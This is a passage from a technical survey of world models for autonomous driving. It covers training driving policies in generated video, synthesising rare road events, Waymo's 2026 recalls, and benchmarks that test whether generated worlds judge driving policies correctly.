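*DreamerAD* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains a driving policy on imagined futures. It starts from Epona, which needs 100 denoising steps and about two seconds to generate each frame, and retrains it with the shortcut method that Dreamer 4 uses, so that each frame needs only one step and 0.03 seconds. The policy trains directly on the resulting latent states, and the decoder runs only when a person wants to see the images.

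A second network predicts the reward from these latent states. To train it, the team takes up to 256 trajectories per scene from a fixed set of 8,192 and runs them through NAVSIM's rule-based simulator. The simulator gives each trajectory eight scores, for things such as collisions, traffic lights and progress, at each half second up to four seconds. Like WoTE's formula, the total reward adds the weighted logarithms of the safety scores to the logarithm of a weighted sum of the other scores, which makes safety dominate. With a weight of 1, a drop in the collision score from 0.99 to 0.5 lowers the total reward by 0.68, and a drop to 0.01 lowers it by 4.6.

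Epona learned from competent driving, so its predictions become unreliable when a trajectory departs far from what a human would do. DreamerAD therefore uses only trajectories that end within 10 metres of the human driver's final position along the road, within 5 metres to the side, and within 20 degrees of the driver's final heading. These limits also exclude some sensible choices. If the recorded driver passed the van at 10 metres per second, covering 40 metres in four seconds, any trajectory averaging less than 7.5 metres per second is excluded, so the reward network never learns from that scene how good it would have been to brake harder.

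On the second version of NAVSIM, which adds traffic lights and lane keeping to the score, training in imagination raised the score from Epona's 85.1 to 87.7. Progress fell from 88.6 to 87.8 because the car drove more cautiously. Sampling trajectories the way WorldRFT does gave a score of 86.6, which Yang and colleagues attribute to jerky trajectories that made the world model's errors worse. Using 16 denoising steps instead of one made no difference.

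As with WoTE, part of the gain may come from learning the benchmark's scoring rules. The main ablations don't include a policy trained directly on the simulator's scores, which would show how much the imagined futures contribute.

### comma.ai: practising recovery

*Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan et al., 2025) describes a comma.ai system that needs no reward. The policy learns from human driving and practises correcting its own mistakes in generated video.

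The simulator is a diffusion transformer with 500 million parameters, trained on 400,000 one-minute recordings, or about 6,700 hours. It generates five frames per second at 128 × 256 pixels, with 15 denoising steps for each. Unlike an ordinary world model, it also receives a glimpse of the future. If $o$ stands for images and $q$ for the car's poses, it learns

$$p(o_T \mid o_{<T},\, q_{\le T},\, o_F,\, q_F),$$

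where $F$ is one second of the same recording that begins up to nine seconds into the clip. The past covers two seconds. The generated scene has to lead to the recorded future, so in one published example a traffic light turns green in time for the car to drive on.

An extra output of the network, the *plan head*, predicts a path from the car's present position to that future. Suppose the policy has let the car drift half a metre to the right, and the human driver was in the middle of the lane five seconds later. The plan head produces a path back to the middle, and the policy is trained to output the first action along that path. Without the known future, the predicted path does not tend to return from a bad position.

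During training, many copies of the policy drive in parallel. After each action, a model of the vehicle calculates its new pose, accounting for effects such as delayed steering and wind. The world model generates the view from that pose, and the plan head supplies the action that the policy should have taken. The policy learns to predict that action from the last two seconds of images, without seeing the future. This way, it gets corrections in the situations that its own errors produce.

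A policy could also exploit flaws in the generated images. Goff and colleagues had first built a simpler simulator that estimates the depth of a recorded image and redraws it from a shifted position. The image became more distorted as the car moved further from the recorded path, so the policy could infer its error from the distortions. They therefore add noise to the features that the policy receives. The noise limits the features to about 700 bits per image, which leaves little room for information about fine distortions. A feature with signal-to-noise ratio SNR can carry at most $\frac{1}{2}\log_2(1+\mathrm{SNR})$ bits, so 700 features with a ratio of 3 would reach the limit.

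The team compared three policies. One learned only from recordings (off-policy), and the other two learned from their own driving in one of the simulators (on-policy). The team ran the driving tests in MetaDrive, a separate, hand-built simulator.

| Test | Recordings only | Redrawn images | World model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned to a good lane position | 5 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Completed a lane change | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
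| Average error against human trajectories | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |

The policy that matched human trajectories best failed most of the driving tests. This is strong evidence that a policy benefits from practising on its own mistakes, and that open-loop error can rank policies in the wrong order. Training with a generative model and training with redrawn images worked almost equally well, so the results don't show that the generative model is better. The world model is expected to do better in situations that redrawing handles badly, such as night driving, moving traffic and shifts of more than about 4 metres.

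The world model understated the car's sideways movements. In 1,500 rollouts, Goff and colleagues commanded a smooth drift of 0.5 metres to the left or right over 25 frames, then used a separate network to estimate the drift from the generated images. The images showed a drift in the commanded direction, but a smaller one. A policy that trains in this model therefore gets images that make its mistakes look smaller than they were. Drifts like these were probably rare in the recordings, because human drivers seldom drift half a metre for no reason.

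comma.ai has used both on-policy versions in openpilot, its open-source driver-assistance system. In about two months of driving by 500 users, the version trained in the world model was switched on for 29.9% of the driving time and 52.5% of the distance, compared with 27.6% and 48.1% for the version trained on redrawn images. These figures show that drivers found the system useful, but they don't measure safety. The learned policy also controlled only the steering. A conventional cruise control set the speed, using radar and a detector for the vehicle ahead, so whether to slow down for a parked van was never the policy's decision.

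### Xiaomi: reinforcement learning in generated video

The carmaker Xiaomi trains a policy that controls both speed and steering, and gives it a reward. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), published in November, describes a video model based on Wan, with about 5 billion parameters and up to seven camera views. Ordinary recordings contain few accidents, so the team added three sets of clips:

- 37,000 from graphics engines and CARLA, including drives in which the team disturbed the behaviour of the car itself or of a vehicle placed next to it
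- 29,000 from video generators, which combined real road scenes with new hazards, after checks on details such as reaction times and braking distances
- 12,000 from public sources, such as footage of real collisions

Together, the added clips make up about 0.6% of the 12.6 million training clips. Xiaomi used them in the first two stages of training but not in the last, which cuts the model to two denoising steps so that it runs fast enough for simulation. According to the report, this last stage tends to reduce the variety of the output. The report includes no test of how well the fast model still reproduces rare events, or of how much the added clips improved the driving policy.

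In the training loop, the policy proposes a trajectory, and a controller and a simple vehicle model compute where the car would go. The world model then generates the next camera images from a map, the car's pose and the positions of obstacles. PPO uses the rewards to update the policy and limits how much each update can change it.

The simulator calculates the reward from the map and the positions, without interpreting the images. It is a weighted sum of six terms, for progress, staying on the drivable area, time to collision, collisions, leaving the road and comfort. A collision gives −1 before weighting. If $t_{\min}$ is the shortest time to collision in seconds, the corresponding term is

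$$r_{\text{TTC}} = -\max\left(0, \min\left(1, \frac{3 - t_{\min}}{1.5}\right)\right).$$

The penalty is 0 at a gap of 3 seconds, 0.5 at 2.25 seconds, and 1 at 1.5 seconds or less. It therefore begins well before the policy hits anything, whereas WorldRFT's all-or-nothing reward gives no such early signal. The report doesn't include the weights, so it is unknown how much lost progress would equal the penalty for a collision.

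Xiaomi tested the result on 1,000 NAVSIM test scenes, run in closed loop in its own simulator:

| Policy | Collisions | Scenes completed | Shortest time to collision | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 1.4% | 80.3% | 0.50 s | 81.0% |
| ST-JEPA | 1.2% | 95.2% | 0.61 s | 84.7% |
| Policy trained in the world model | 0.4% | 96.3% | 0.74 s | 84.5% |

The trained policy had 4 collisions, compared with 12 for the better baseline, and made almost as much progress. These counts are small, and the policy was trained and tested in the same simulator, though on different scenes. If it had learned to exploit an error in the generated images, that would probably not be detected in this test. However, Xiaomi reports that the simulator ranked six versions of its driving policy in the same order as road tests did, for both dangerous lane changes and late braking.

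In one published example, the baseline waits behind a stopped vehicle until another car hits it from behind, while the trained policy drives around the obstacle. A real driver approaching from behind would probably have stopped. If the simulated traffic only replays recorded movements, the policy may have learned to overestimate the danger of waiting.

The team also used the world model to provide features for a planner that ranks candidate trajectories. This raised the planner's PDM score on NAVSIM from 94.9 to 95.3, both above the human drivers' 94.8.

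### Sources of reward and guards against exploitation

| System | What the policy learns from | Main guards against model exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| World on rails | Hand-written reward, calculated from recorded positions | The model predicts only the car's own motion |
| Think2Drive | Hand-written reward in CARLA | New experience from the simulator |
| WorldRFT | Overlap with other road users | Penalty for leaving the pretrained policy |
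| DreamerAD | Network trained on simulator scores | Trajectories close to human ones, and penalties for leaving human driving and the earlier policy |
| comma.ai | Actions from the plan head | A recorded future, and a limit on image information |
| Xiaomi | Hand-written reward, calculated from a map and positions | Reward independent of the images, and small updates |

A policy can exploit a learned reward, such as DreamerAD's, as well as the world model, which makes the restriction to familiar trajectories especially important. A reward calculated from positions is harder to exploit. If a pedestrian vanishes from Xiaomi's generated video, as the ball did in models of Pong, the policy still loses points for hitting that pedestrian. But a penalty for hitting someone missing from the video may lead the policy to brake for the wrong reasons. Xiaomi limits how much each update can change the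 policy, but many updates can still move it far from its starting point, whereas WorldRFT and DreamerAD penalise the total distance from that point.

comma.ai's policy has no reward to maximise, so it has less reason to seek out the model's errors. In exchange, it can't learn to drive better than the people in the recordings.

It is also possible to learn from bad driving without simulating it during training. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning*, search a fixed set of about 16,000 trajectories for ones that lie 0.3 to 1 metre from the human's on average but score zero in NAVSIM's simulator. Training then pushes the policy away from them with the loss

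$$\max(0,\; 0.9\,a - d),$$

where $a$ is the distance of the bad trajectory from the human's and $d$ is its distance from the policy's. If the bad trajectory is 0.8 metres from the human's, the loss applies only while the policy is within 0.72 metres of it, so it never pushes against perfect imitation. The resulting system, NegWAM, scored 93.3 on the standard test of NAVSIM's second version, compared with 92.9 for the best baseline. In HUGSIM, a closed-loop benchmark on which it had not trained, it scored 30.6 against DriveWAM's 27.2. The method depends on the simulator's rules to recognise a failure, but it can't suffer from a world model's errors during that training because it generates no rollouts.

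Unlike MuZero, none of these policies searches a tree of futures before acting. Chen and colleagues tested a simpler search that used their model of the car's motion to look for the best actions at every step. In dense traffic in the training town, it completed 72% of routes, compared with 96% for their trained policy. The search had the exact positions of other road users but treated them as stationary. A search over generated futures could avoid that assumption, but even at DreamerAD's 0.03 seconds per frame, 50 simulations run one after another would take 1.5 seconds.

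## Generating rare driving events for training and testing

Xiaomi added synthetic accidents to its world model's training data because ordinary recordings contain so few. Other developers do the same for much of the *long tail*, the many kinds of event that each rarely appear in recorded driving.

### Miles per event

In Autonomous Vehicle International, Wayve gives two figures for the United States: one crash for about every 535,000 miles driven, and a collision with a tree in 0.064% of crashes. Together they imply one tree collision every

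$$\frac{535{,}000}{0.00064} \approx 836 \text{ million miles}.$$

The first figure agrees with official statistics. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts 2023* reports 6,138,359 police-reported crashes in 3.247 trillion miles, or one every 529,000 miles. The second figure looks too low. A share of 0.064% would be about 3,900 tree collisions a year, but *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026), from the American road-safety institute IIHS, reports 3,456 deaths in crashes where the most harmful impact was with a tree. If there were only 3,900 tree collisions a year, nearly all of them would be fatal. Wayve's percentage probably counts only fatal collisions, and milder ones must be much more common.

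Fatal collisions with trees are still far too rare to collect from real driving. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Human drivers would average 0.32 fatal tree collisions over that distance. At that rate, a fleet would need to drive about 2.5 billion miles to have a 95% chance of recording at least one.

Training sets are much smaller than this. NVIDIA adapted its Cosmos video model to driving with about 20,000 hours of recordings. At an average of 30 mph, these would cover 600,000 miles, about the distance driven for each police-reported crash of any kind. An individual car is involved in a crash somewhat more often, because many crashes involve two vehicles. The datasets researchers use to compare systems also contain few rare events. *WOD-E2E* (2025), which introduces a Waymo dataset of rare situations, reports that NAVSIM and similar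 collections consist mostly of ordinary driving, so testing on them reveals little about how a system handles the unusual cases.

### From a missing event to a training clip

*Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (Ren, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes NVIDIA's method for generating data on rare driving events. Developers first have to identify what their training data lacks. Ren and colleagues noticed that theirs contained few sharp left turns or scenes with vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists. They searched unlabelled recordings and found 1,000 clips of these situations to use as starting points.

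The next step is to specify the new scene. As in OmniDreams, software draws the road layout and boxes for other road users from the car camera's viewpoint. The layout can come from a labelled recording, a traffic simulator or a person using a 3D editor. For video without labels, such as dashcam footage of a crash, a second network estimates the layout. Users can also move the camera along a new path to show what a different manoeuvre would have looked like.

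A text description sets the appearance of each generated clip. A language model rewrites the original clip's description for seven conditions: morning, golden hour, night, sun, rain, snow and fog. It is instructed to change only the time or the surroundings, not the events. A recording of a child walking past a parked van on a sunny day can therefore become seven clips with the same movements.

A diffusion model then generates about four seconds of video from the front camera, and another model generates the other cameras' views for roughly the first two seconds. A vision-language model checks each clip for objects that vanish, change shape or flicker, and it rejected 3% of the clips. This filter receives only the video, so it can't detect a clip that looks good but doesn't match its labels. It is also instructed to accept minor imperfections. Ren and colleagues don't report how many flawed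 clips it missed.

Finally, the developers mix synthetic clips with real ones. Ren and colleagues tried ratios of up to 3 synthetic clips per real clip in each pass through the training data.

### Why the labels can stay correct

In this pipeline, the labels exist first and the model generates pixels to fit them. Normally, a person or a program labels each object in an existing image.

For a simple camera with focal length $f$, measured in pixels, a point $X$ metres to the side, $Y$ metres up and $Z$ metres ahead appears at

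$$(u, v) = \left(\frac{fX}{Z}, \frac{fY}{Z}\right)$$

relative to the image's centre. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a child 1.2 metres tall and 20 metres away is 60 pixels tall. Turning the sunshine into fog doesn't change this calculation, so the original box still marks the child's position.

This works only if the generator follows the drawing. If it leaves out the child, the detector learns to report a child where there is none. If a text prompt adds a moose without a corresponding box, the detector learns to ignore the moose. In dense fog, the label may also mark a distant pedestrian whom no camera could see.

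A driving policy also learns from the recorded trajectory, and a change in the weather can make that trajectory wrong. A car braking from speed $v$ needs a distance of about $v^2/(2\mu g)$, where $\mu$ is the grip of the tyres and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. At 15 metres per second, this is 16 metres on a dry road with a grip of 0.7, and 57 metres on snow with a grip of 0.2. If the original driver stopped within 20 metres, a policy trained on the snowy version would learn to leave only 20 metres for stopping, which is dangerous on snow, even though the bounding boxes would still be correct.

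### The Waymo World Model

In February 2026, Waymo announced a generator for the same purpose, the Waymo World Model. It is based on Genie 3, a general Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments and was trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce both camera images and lidar data. The aim is to apply what Genie 3 learned from ordinary video to lidar, which such video doesn't include. Waymo can then generate lidar data for an elephant in the road, although its cars may never have scanned one.

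Engineers can control a scene by setting the car's driving actions, by changing the layout (including traffic signals and the behaviour of other road users), or by describing the time of day, the weather or an entire scene in words. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a lion, a truck blocking the road and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture.

The model can also simulate changes to a real drive. Suppose a Waymo car gave way in a narrow street, and engineers want to know whether it could safely have gone first. They replay the start of the recording, give the car a different route, and have the model generate what the sensors would have recorded along it. The model can do this even far from the original route, where Gaussian splatting breaks down. It can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would have recorded there.

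Waymo (2026) later justified investing in such simulations by arguing that replaying recordings is not enough to prepare for events such as a vehicle suddenly cutting across three lanes. The announcement of its world model shows that the model can produce these scenes, but includes no measurements of whether cars trained or tested on them drive better.

### Measured gains

Ren and colleagues measured what synthetic clips added by training the same networks with and without them. The table shows results on NVIDIA's own recordings. The detection scores run from 0 to 1. The trajectory error is the average distance over five seconds between the human driver's path and the best of the policy's predictions.

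| Task | Real clips | Synthetic clips per real clip | Real data only | With synthetic data | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding lane lines | 2,000 | 1 | 0.532 | 0.566 | +6% |
| Finding vehicles, one camera | 2,000 | 1 | 0.299 | 0.337 | +13% |
| Finding vehicles, one camera | 20,000 | 1 | 0.459 | 0.489 | +7% |
| Finding vehicles, six cameras | 2,000 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.345 | +4% |
| Trajectory error (lower is better) | 30,000 | 3 | 1.307 | 1.183 | −9% |
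| Trajectory error (lower is better) | 135,000 | 3 | 1.026 | 0.976 | −5% |

The gains from synthetic data shrink as the amount of real data grows, but they don't disappear. With 2,000 real clips, synthetic data improved lane-line detection in fog by 9%. With 20,000 real clips and half as many synthetic ones, the improvement was 2.4%. Ren and colleagues attribute this to saturation and expect more varied synthetic scenes to help further.

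Each real clip improved performance much more than each synthetic clip. Increasing the training set from 2,000 to 20,000 real clips raised the single-camera vehicle score from 0.299 to 0.459, about four times the gain from adding synthetic clips to the smaller set. For trajectories, training on 100,000 real clips with three synthetic clips each gave an error of 1.003, lower than the error from training on 135,000 real clips alone. The synthetic data therefore replaced at least 35,000 real clips, but this required generating 300,000 synthetic ones.

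Some of the benefit doesn't require a world model. Ren and colleagues also tried Albumentations, a standard program that imitates rain, fog or darkness by changing pixels. On NVIDIA's recordings it raised the lane score from 0.532 to 0.548, nearly half of the improvement in the table. Generated video had a clearer advantage on extreme-weather clips from Waymo's public dataset, where the score was 0.378 with real data only, at most 0.389 with Albumentations and up to 0.417 with generated video.

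More synthetic data was not always better either. With six cameras, increasing the synthetic data to one clip per real clip reduced the vehicle score from 0.345 to 0.335, almost the same as with no synthetic data. For networks that detect objects in lidar data, synthetic scans raised the average score from 0.289 to 0.297 but made car detection slightly worse.

In another experiment, Ren and colleagues added synthetic clips to a small set of human-labeled real clips. With 1,000 real clips, the vehicle score rose by 55%, about the same gain as from collecting nine times as many real clips. However, the synthetic clips used layouts from 52,000 other recorded drives, so the gain reflects both the generator and a large amount of additional real traffic data.

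The most relevant test for rare events used the clips of vulnerable road users and sharp left turns. Ren and colleagues kept 400 of the 1,000 clips for testing, added the others to the 135,000 training clips, and generated about 3,000 versions in different weather. Adding synthetic clips equal to 2% of the training set reduced the trajectory error from 0.774 to 0.692 in scenes with vulnerable road users, and from 1.269 to 1.186 in left turns. The error across all scenes hardly changed, at 0.923 compared with 0.920.

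So choosing the right events helped more than adding many random ones. But the synthetic clips also trained the policy more often on those few hundred real scenes. Repeating the original clips might have produced part of the same gain, and Ren and colleagues don't report that comparison. They also measured only the distance from recorded trajectories. In comma.ai's experiments, the policy with the lowest error of this kind was the worst at recovering from mistakes, so the gain doesn't establish that the car would avoid more collisions.

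### What a generator cannot supply

Ren and colleagues acknowledge that generative models often struggle with accidents and extreme weather because the recordings they learn from lack such events. A model can combine a familiar street with familiar snow, but the result is missing two things that a decision may need.

Adding generated clips of a rare event makes it more frequent in the training data than on the road. Suppose a company has 1,000 recordings of cars passing parked vans, and a child steps out in one of them. If the company adds 100 generated clips in which a child steps out, the event occurs in 101 of 1,100 clips, or 9%. A policy that learned this rate would slow down for every parked van. With the rewards in the original example, slowing down is the better choice only if the chance is above 1 in 430, which is higher than the recorded rate of 1 in 1,000.

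The company could give each of the 101 clips a weight of 1/101, so that together they count as a single event. That restores the recorded rate of 1 in 1,000, but with only one event, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180. This range is too wide to determine whether the car should keep its speed or slow down. Only more real observations, not more generated clips, can narrow it.

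This matters less for perception. A detector should recognise a child in fog however rarely it meets one, which may help explain why synthetic weather gave such clear gains. For testing, developers can also keep frequency separate:

$$\text{crashes per mile} = \sum_e (\text{events of type } e \text{ per mile}) \times P(\text{crash} \mid e).$$

Road statistics show how often an event occurs, and the simulator is used to estimate how often the policy crashes when it does. If another driver cuts in dangerously once every 100,000 miles, and the policy crashes in 1% of the generated cases, it would have one such crash every 10 million miles. This method covers only events that someone has thought to list, and its estimates can be no more accurate than the simulator. If the generated drivers cut in more gently than real ones and the true crash probability is 5%, the policy would have one such crash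 every 2 million miles.

The second thing missing is evidence that the physics is right. Waymo's flooded street looks convincing, but a safe decision depends on how deep the water is and what it does to the car. A model trained on few examples of cars entering deep water has little basis for predicting either. The video could show a car driving through smoothly when a real one would stall.

The main answer to this objection is training on general video, as with Genie 3 and Cosmos. As noted for OmniDreams, this helps more with how unusual things look than with how they respond to an approaching car. A separate vehicle model, like those comma.ai and Xiaomi use, can calculate the car's own motion and could account for reduced grip on snow, but no comparably simple formula predicts where a frightened animal will run.

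Generated events have firmer support when they start from recordings of real failures. A dashcam recording of a collision shows an event that was physically possible, with real positions and timing. Changing only the weather or the vehicles' colours keeps the generated video close to that evidence. But if engineers make the other car arrive half a second later, the recording no longer shows how both drivers would have reacted, so engineers have to specify those reactions or generate them with the model. Such recordings also can't be used to estimate how often collisions happen, because people share footage of dramatic crashes and delete hours of uneventful driving.

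### Waymo's recalls

In 2026, Waymo had trouble with flooded roads and closed construction zones, which its world model might help it practise. It issued a flood-related recall earlier in the year (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). In June, it recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis because their software could fail to recognise construction zones and ramp closures on freeways. ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026), which cites NHTSA's recall document, reports several cases of cars entering closed areas in San Francisco and Phoenix.

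The problem returned in the autumn. Rivers reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). A further recall covered 4,488 vehicles. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a permanent solution and keeping its cars off freeways.

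These recalls show that a company can generate a type of event and still have cars that handle it badly. Waymo, for example, had published its video of a flooded street in February. It is unclear from the recalls whether Waymo had used generated floods or closures to train or test the cars involved, or whether doing so would have prevented the incidents, so they don't show that synthetic training failed. They are also weak evidence about overall safety. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the eleven incidents, and its own figures give 0.01 crashes with serious or fatal injuries per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers.

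The construction zones are the more informative case because identifying the missing event was evidently not enough to prevent further failures. After the June recall, Waymo knew which event its cars needed to practise and had real examples to start from, but more cars entered closed lanes months later.

Lane closures may also be harder to synthesise than bad weather, because cones change where a car can drive and rain does not. The dataset that Ren and colleagues released has object labels for people, animals and many kinds of vehicle, but no separate category for traffic cones. A developer using those labels could ask for cones in the text prompt, but would still have to mark the closed lane and replace the recorded trajectory if it ran through the cones.

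## Testing whether a generated world judges a driver correctly

A company can run two driving policies in a generated world to predict which will drive better on real roads. The accuracy of that prediction depends on how the images look, whether the generated car follows the path each policy chose, and how other road users respond. Researchers can measure each of these separately, but only a comparison with results on the road shows directly whether the simulation ranks the better policy higher.

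| Property | Usual measurement | What the measurement can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic images | Distance between the statistics of real and generated video (FID, FVD) | Whether the events fit the car's actions |
| Obedience to the commanded motion | Distance between the commanded path and the path recovered from the video | How other road users behave |
| Plausible reactions | People's judgements of generated encounters | How often real road users would react that way |
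| Agreement with real outcomes | Correlation between policies' results in the simulator and in reality | Policies and situations outside the comparison |

### What FID and FVD measure

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two sets of images, and the Fréchet video distance (FVD) compares two sets of clips. Both use a network trained for recognition to turn each image or clip into a list of numbers, called features. If $\mu_r$ and $\Sigma_r$ are the mean and covariance of the features of real video, and $\mu_g$ and $\Sigma_g$ those of generated video, the distance is

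$$\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right).$$

For a single feature, the distance is $(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2+(\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Suppose one feature is 1 when a child steps out from behind the van and 0 otherwise. If this happens in 1% of real clips and in no generated ones, the feature adds 0.01² + 0.0995² = 0.01 to the distance. A brightness feature with the right spread but an average that is off by 0.1 adds the same amount.

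A generator could achieve a perfect FVD of zero and still judge a driver incorrectly. Suppose 1,000 recorded drivers approach a parked van. In 990 recordings, the road is clear and the driver keeps speed. In the other 10, a child steps out and the driver sees the child and brakes in time. A generator that takes the car's speed as input could reproduce this collection exactly by showing a clear road whenever the car keeps its speed and a child whenever it brakes, so a driver who never brakes would never be shown a child.

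Two policies are then tested in the simulator. One never brakes and passes 1,000 generated vans without a collision, though on real roads it would hit a child about 10 times. The other slows down for every van, encounters a child each time and makes less progress. The simulator therefore ranks the more dangerous policy higher, even though the generated images are flawless and the car follows every command.

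### DrivingGen: images against motion

*DrivingGen* (Zhou, Shao et al., 2026) tested 14 video models on 400 driving scenes. Seven were general video generators, two were NVIDIA's Cosmos models for robotics and other physical tasks, and five were built for driving. Half the scenes came from the internet and had more snow, fog and night driving than datasets usually contain. The other half came from five driving datasets and included the path the recorded car took.

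To measure how closely each generated video followed the recorded path, Zhou and colleagues estimated the camera's movement from the video and compared the two paths. They also used a vision-language model to judge whether road users vanished without a valid reason, such as having left the view. The table shows results for six of the models on the scenes with a recorded path. The path error is the average distance between corresponding positions on the two paths, presumably in metres.

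| Model | Type | FVD | Path error | Videos with no unexplained disappearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 | General | 194 | 27.4 | 90% |
| Cosmos-Predict2 | Physical | 261 | 22.4 | 90% |
| Kling 2.1 | General | 321 | 30.0 | 97% |
| Vista | Driving | 393 | 19.7 | 87% |
| UniFuture | Driving | 655 | 20.2 | 88% |
| VaViM | Driving | 1,222 | 41.9 | 97% |

Vista followed the path best, though its FVD was twice that of Wan 2.2. Across all 14 models, the rankings by FVD and by path error are almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order. This is partly because the path was an optional input, and a model that accepts only an image and a text description can hardly follow it. Poor images can also distort the estimate of the camera's movement, so path error doesn't measure only how well a model follows the path.

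The disappearances matter for judging a driver because a policy can't collide with a car that has vanished. About one in eight Vista videos contained at least one disappearance.

DrivingGen has no closed-loop test. It also can't check what happens when the car leaves the recorded path, because all its reference videos show events that really occurred.

### World-in-World: images against decisions

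*World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured whether video models help an agent make decisions, using simulated indoor robots rather than cars. The four tasks were recognising a partly hidden object (551 episodes), reaching the place shown in a photograph (144), answering questions about a building (184) and moving things with a robot arm (200).

At each decision, a policy proposed several plans, the world model generated a video of each, and the agent carried out the plan whose video scored best. It then observed the real result and planned again. Zhang and colleagues tested the video models both as released and after further training on robots' actions and the views that followed.

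| World model used for planning | Objects recognised | Places reached | Arm tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 35.4% | 44.5% |
| SVD (1.5 billion parameters) | 57.7% | 40.3% | 44.0% |
| SVD, trained on actions | 61.0% | 43.1% | 46.5% |
| Cosmos-Predict2 (2 billion) | 55.4% | 36.8% | 44.0% |
| Cosmos-Predict2, trained on actions | 60.3% | 41.7% | 45.0% |
| Wan 2.1 (14 billion) | 58.3% | 38.2% | 44.0% |
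| Wan 2.1, trained on actions | 62.6% | 45.1% | – |

Action training let the small SVD model beat the released version of Wan 2.1, which is nine times larger. Better visual quality did not bring a similar gain. Cosmos scores 0.480 for visual quality on the World-in-World leaderboard and SVD scores 0.371, but agents using Cosmos recognised fewer objects. Most gaps between individual models are small given the number of episodes tested, and the two-point gain with the robot arm is a difference of four episodes. The benefit of action training is more convincing because it appears in nearly every comparison on the first two tasks.

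Zhang and colleagues conclude that controllability matters more than visual quality. They measured controllability by comparing the predicted view after an action with the true one, so their measure reflects how accurately the model predicts the scene as well as whether it follows the action. Their tasks also involved little that reacts to the robot. When a robot turns a corner, the model has to predict a new view of a room, but a driving model also has to predict how other drivers respond when a car pulls out.

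*WorldExam* (2026), a benchmark for world models in general, scores such reactions separately because a model can fail to generate a fitting reaction even when it produces good images, follows its controls and keeps a place consistent when the camera returns.

### What other drivers would have done

A recording shows only how other road users responded to what the driver did. If $Y(a)$ is the movement of the surrounding traffic when the car takes trajectory $a$, each recording supplies $Y$ for one trajectory. A policy under test will usually choose another, and the *counterfactual problem* is that there is then no recorded $Y$ to compare the generated video with.

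NAVSIM replays the recorded traffic, which requires no prediction, but a policy that slows down for the van may then be hit by a replayed car that doesn't brake. Other simulators, such as DriveArena, move the other vehicles with a separate traffic model and use a video model only to draw the result, so the verdict on the policy depends on the traffic model. Seo, Seo and colleagues (2026) report in *BirdDreams* that Wayve's newer GAIA-4 starts from a recorded scene and can make selected road users respond to the policy's car while everything else follows the recording.

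BirdDreams itself, from NVIDIA and the Korean university KAIST, predicts the reactions inside the video model. It starts from a version of OmniDreams that receives no map or boxes, and generates a front-camera video together with a video of the scene drawn simply from above. The drawing has a fixed scale and shows vehicles separately even when they hide one another in the camera view. The camera view shows details missing from the drawing, such as the colour of a traffic light.

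Each video has its own transformer, and the two transformers can exchange information at every layer. Training adds different amounts of noise to the two videos, so the model learns to use whichever is clearer. The loss weights both videos equally, although the camera image is larger. Seo and colleagues trained the model on about 670 hours of driving with labelled roads and vehicles, but once trained it needs only one camera image.

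The drawing also helps the model follow a commanded path. BirdDreams takes the last drawing it generated and moves it as if only the car had moved. A point at position $x$ relative to the car at time $t$ comes from the position

$$R(\theta_r)^{\mathsf T}\left(R(\theta_t)\,x + p_t - p_r\right)$$

in the earlier drawing, where $p$ is the car's position, $\theta$ its heading, $R$ a rotation and $r$ the earlier moment. The drawing covers 69.3 metres with 480 pixels, so driving 10 metres straight ahead shifts everything stationary by 69 pixels. The model receives these shifted drawings as a guide and has to predict how the other vehicles depart from them.

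The table shows results when the models received the recorded path, on 200 clips from an NVIDIA dataset and 150 scenes from nuScenes.

| Model | Path error, NVIDIA clips (m) | FVD, NVIDIA clips | Path error, nuScenes (m) | FVD, nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vista | 9.65 | 341 | 6.65 | 408 |
| DrivingDojo | 9.87 | 410 | 3.81 | 407 |
| OmniDreams, camera view only | 5.88 | 272 | 5.38 | 343 |
| BirdDreams | 3.83 | 239 | 3.42 | 294 |

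BirdDreams followed the path best and had the lowest FVD on both datasets. DrivingDojo was almost as obedient on nuScenes, despite much worse images.

To test how surrounding vehicles react, Seo and colleagues gave BirdDreams and a camera-only OmniDreams the same starting image, the same map and a path that the recorded driver had not taken. Twenty-five people each compared 15 pairs of videos and judged which video in each pair showed the surrounding vehicles behaving more realistically. They preferred BirdDreams in 57% of comparisons and OmniDreams in 24%, and judged the other 19% to be ties.

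The evidence on reactions specifically is weaker. Participants flagged a missing reaction in 19% of all comparisons for OmniDreams and 11% for BirdDreams, but they listed faults only in the video they rejected, and they rejected OmniDreams more than twice as often. Among rejected videos, they flagged a missing reaction in about 33% of those from OmniDreams and 46% of those from BirdDreams. BirdDreams' advantage lay more in avoiding impossible movements and unnatural driving.

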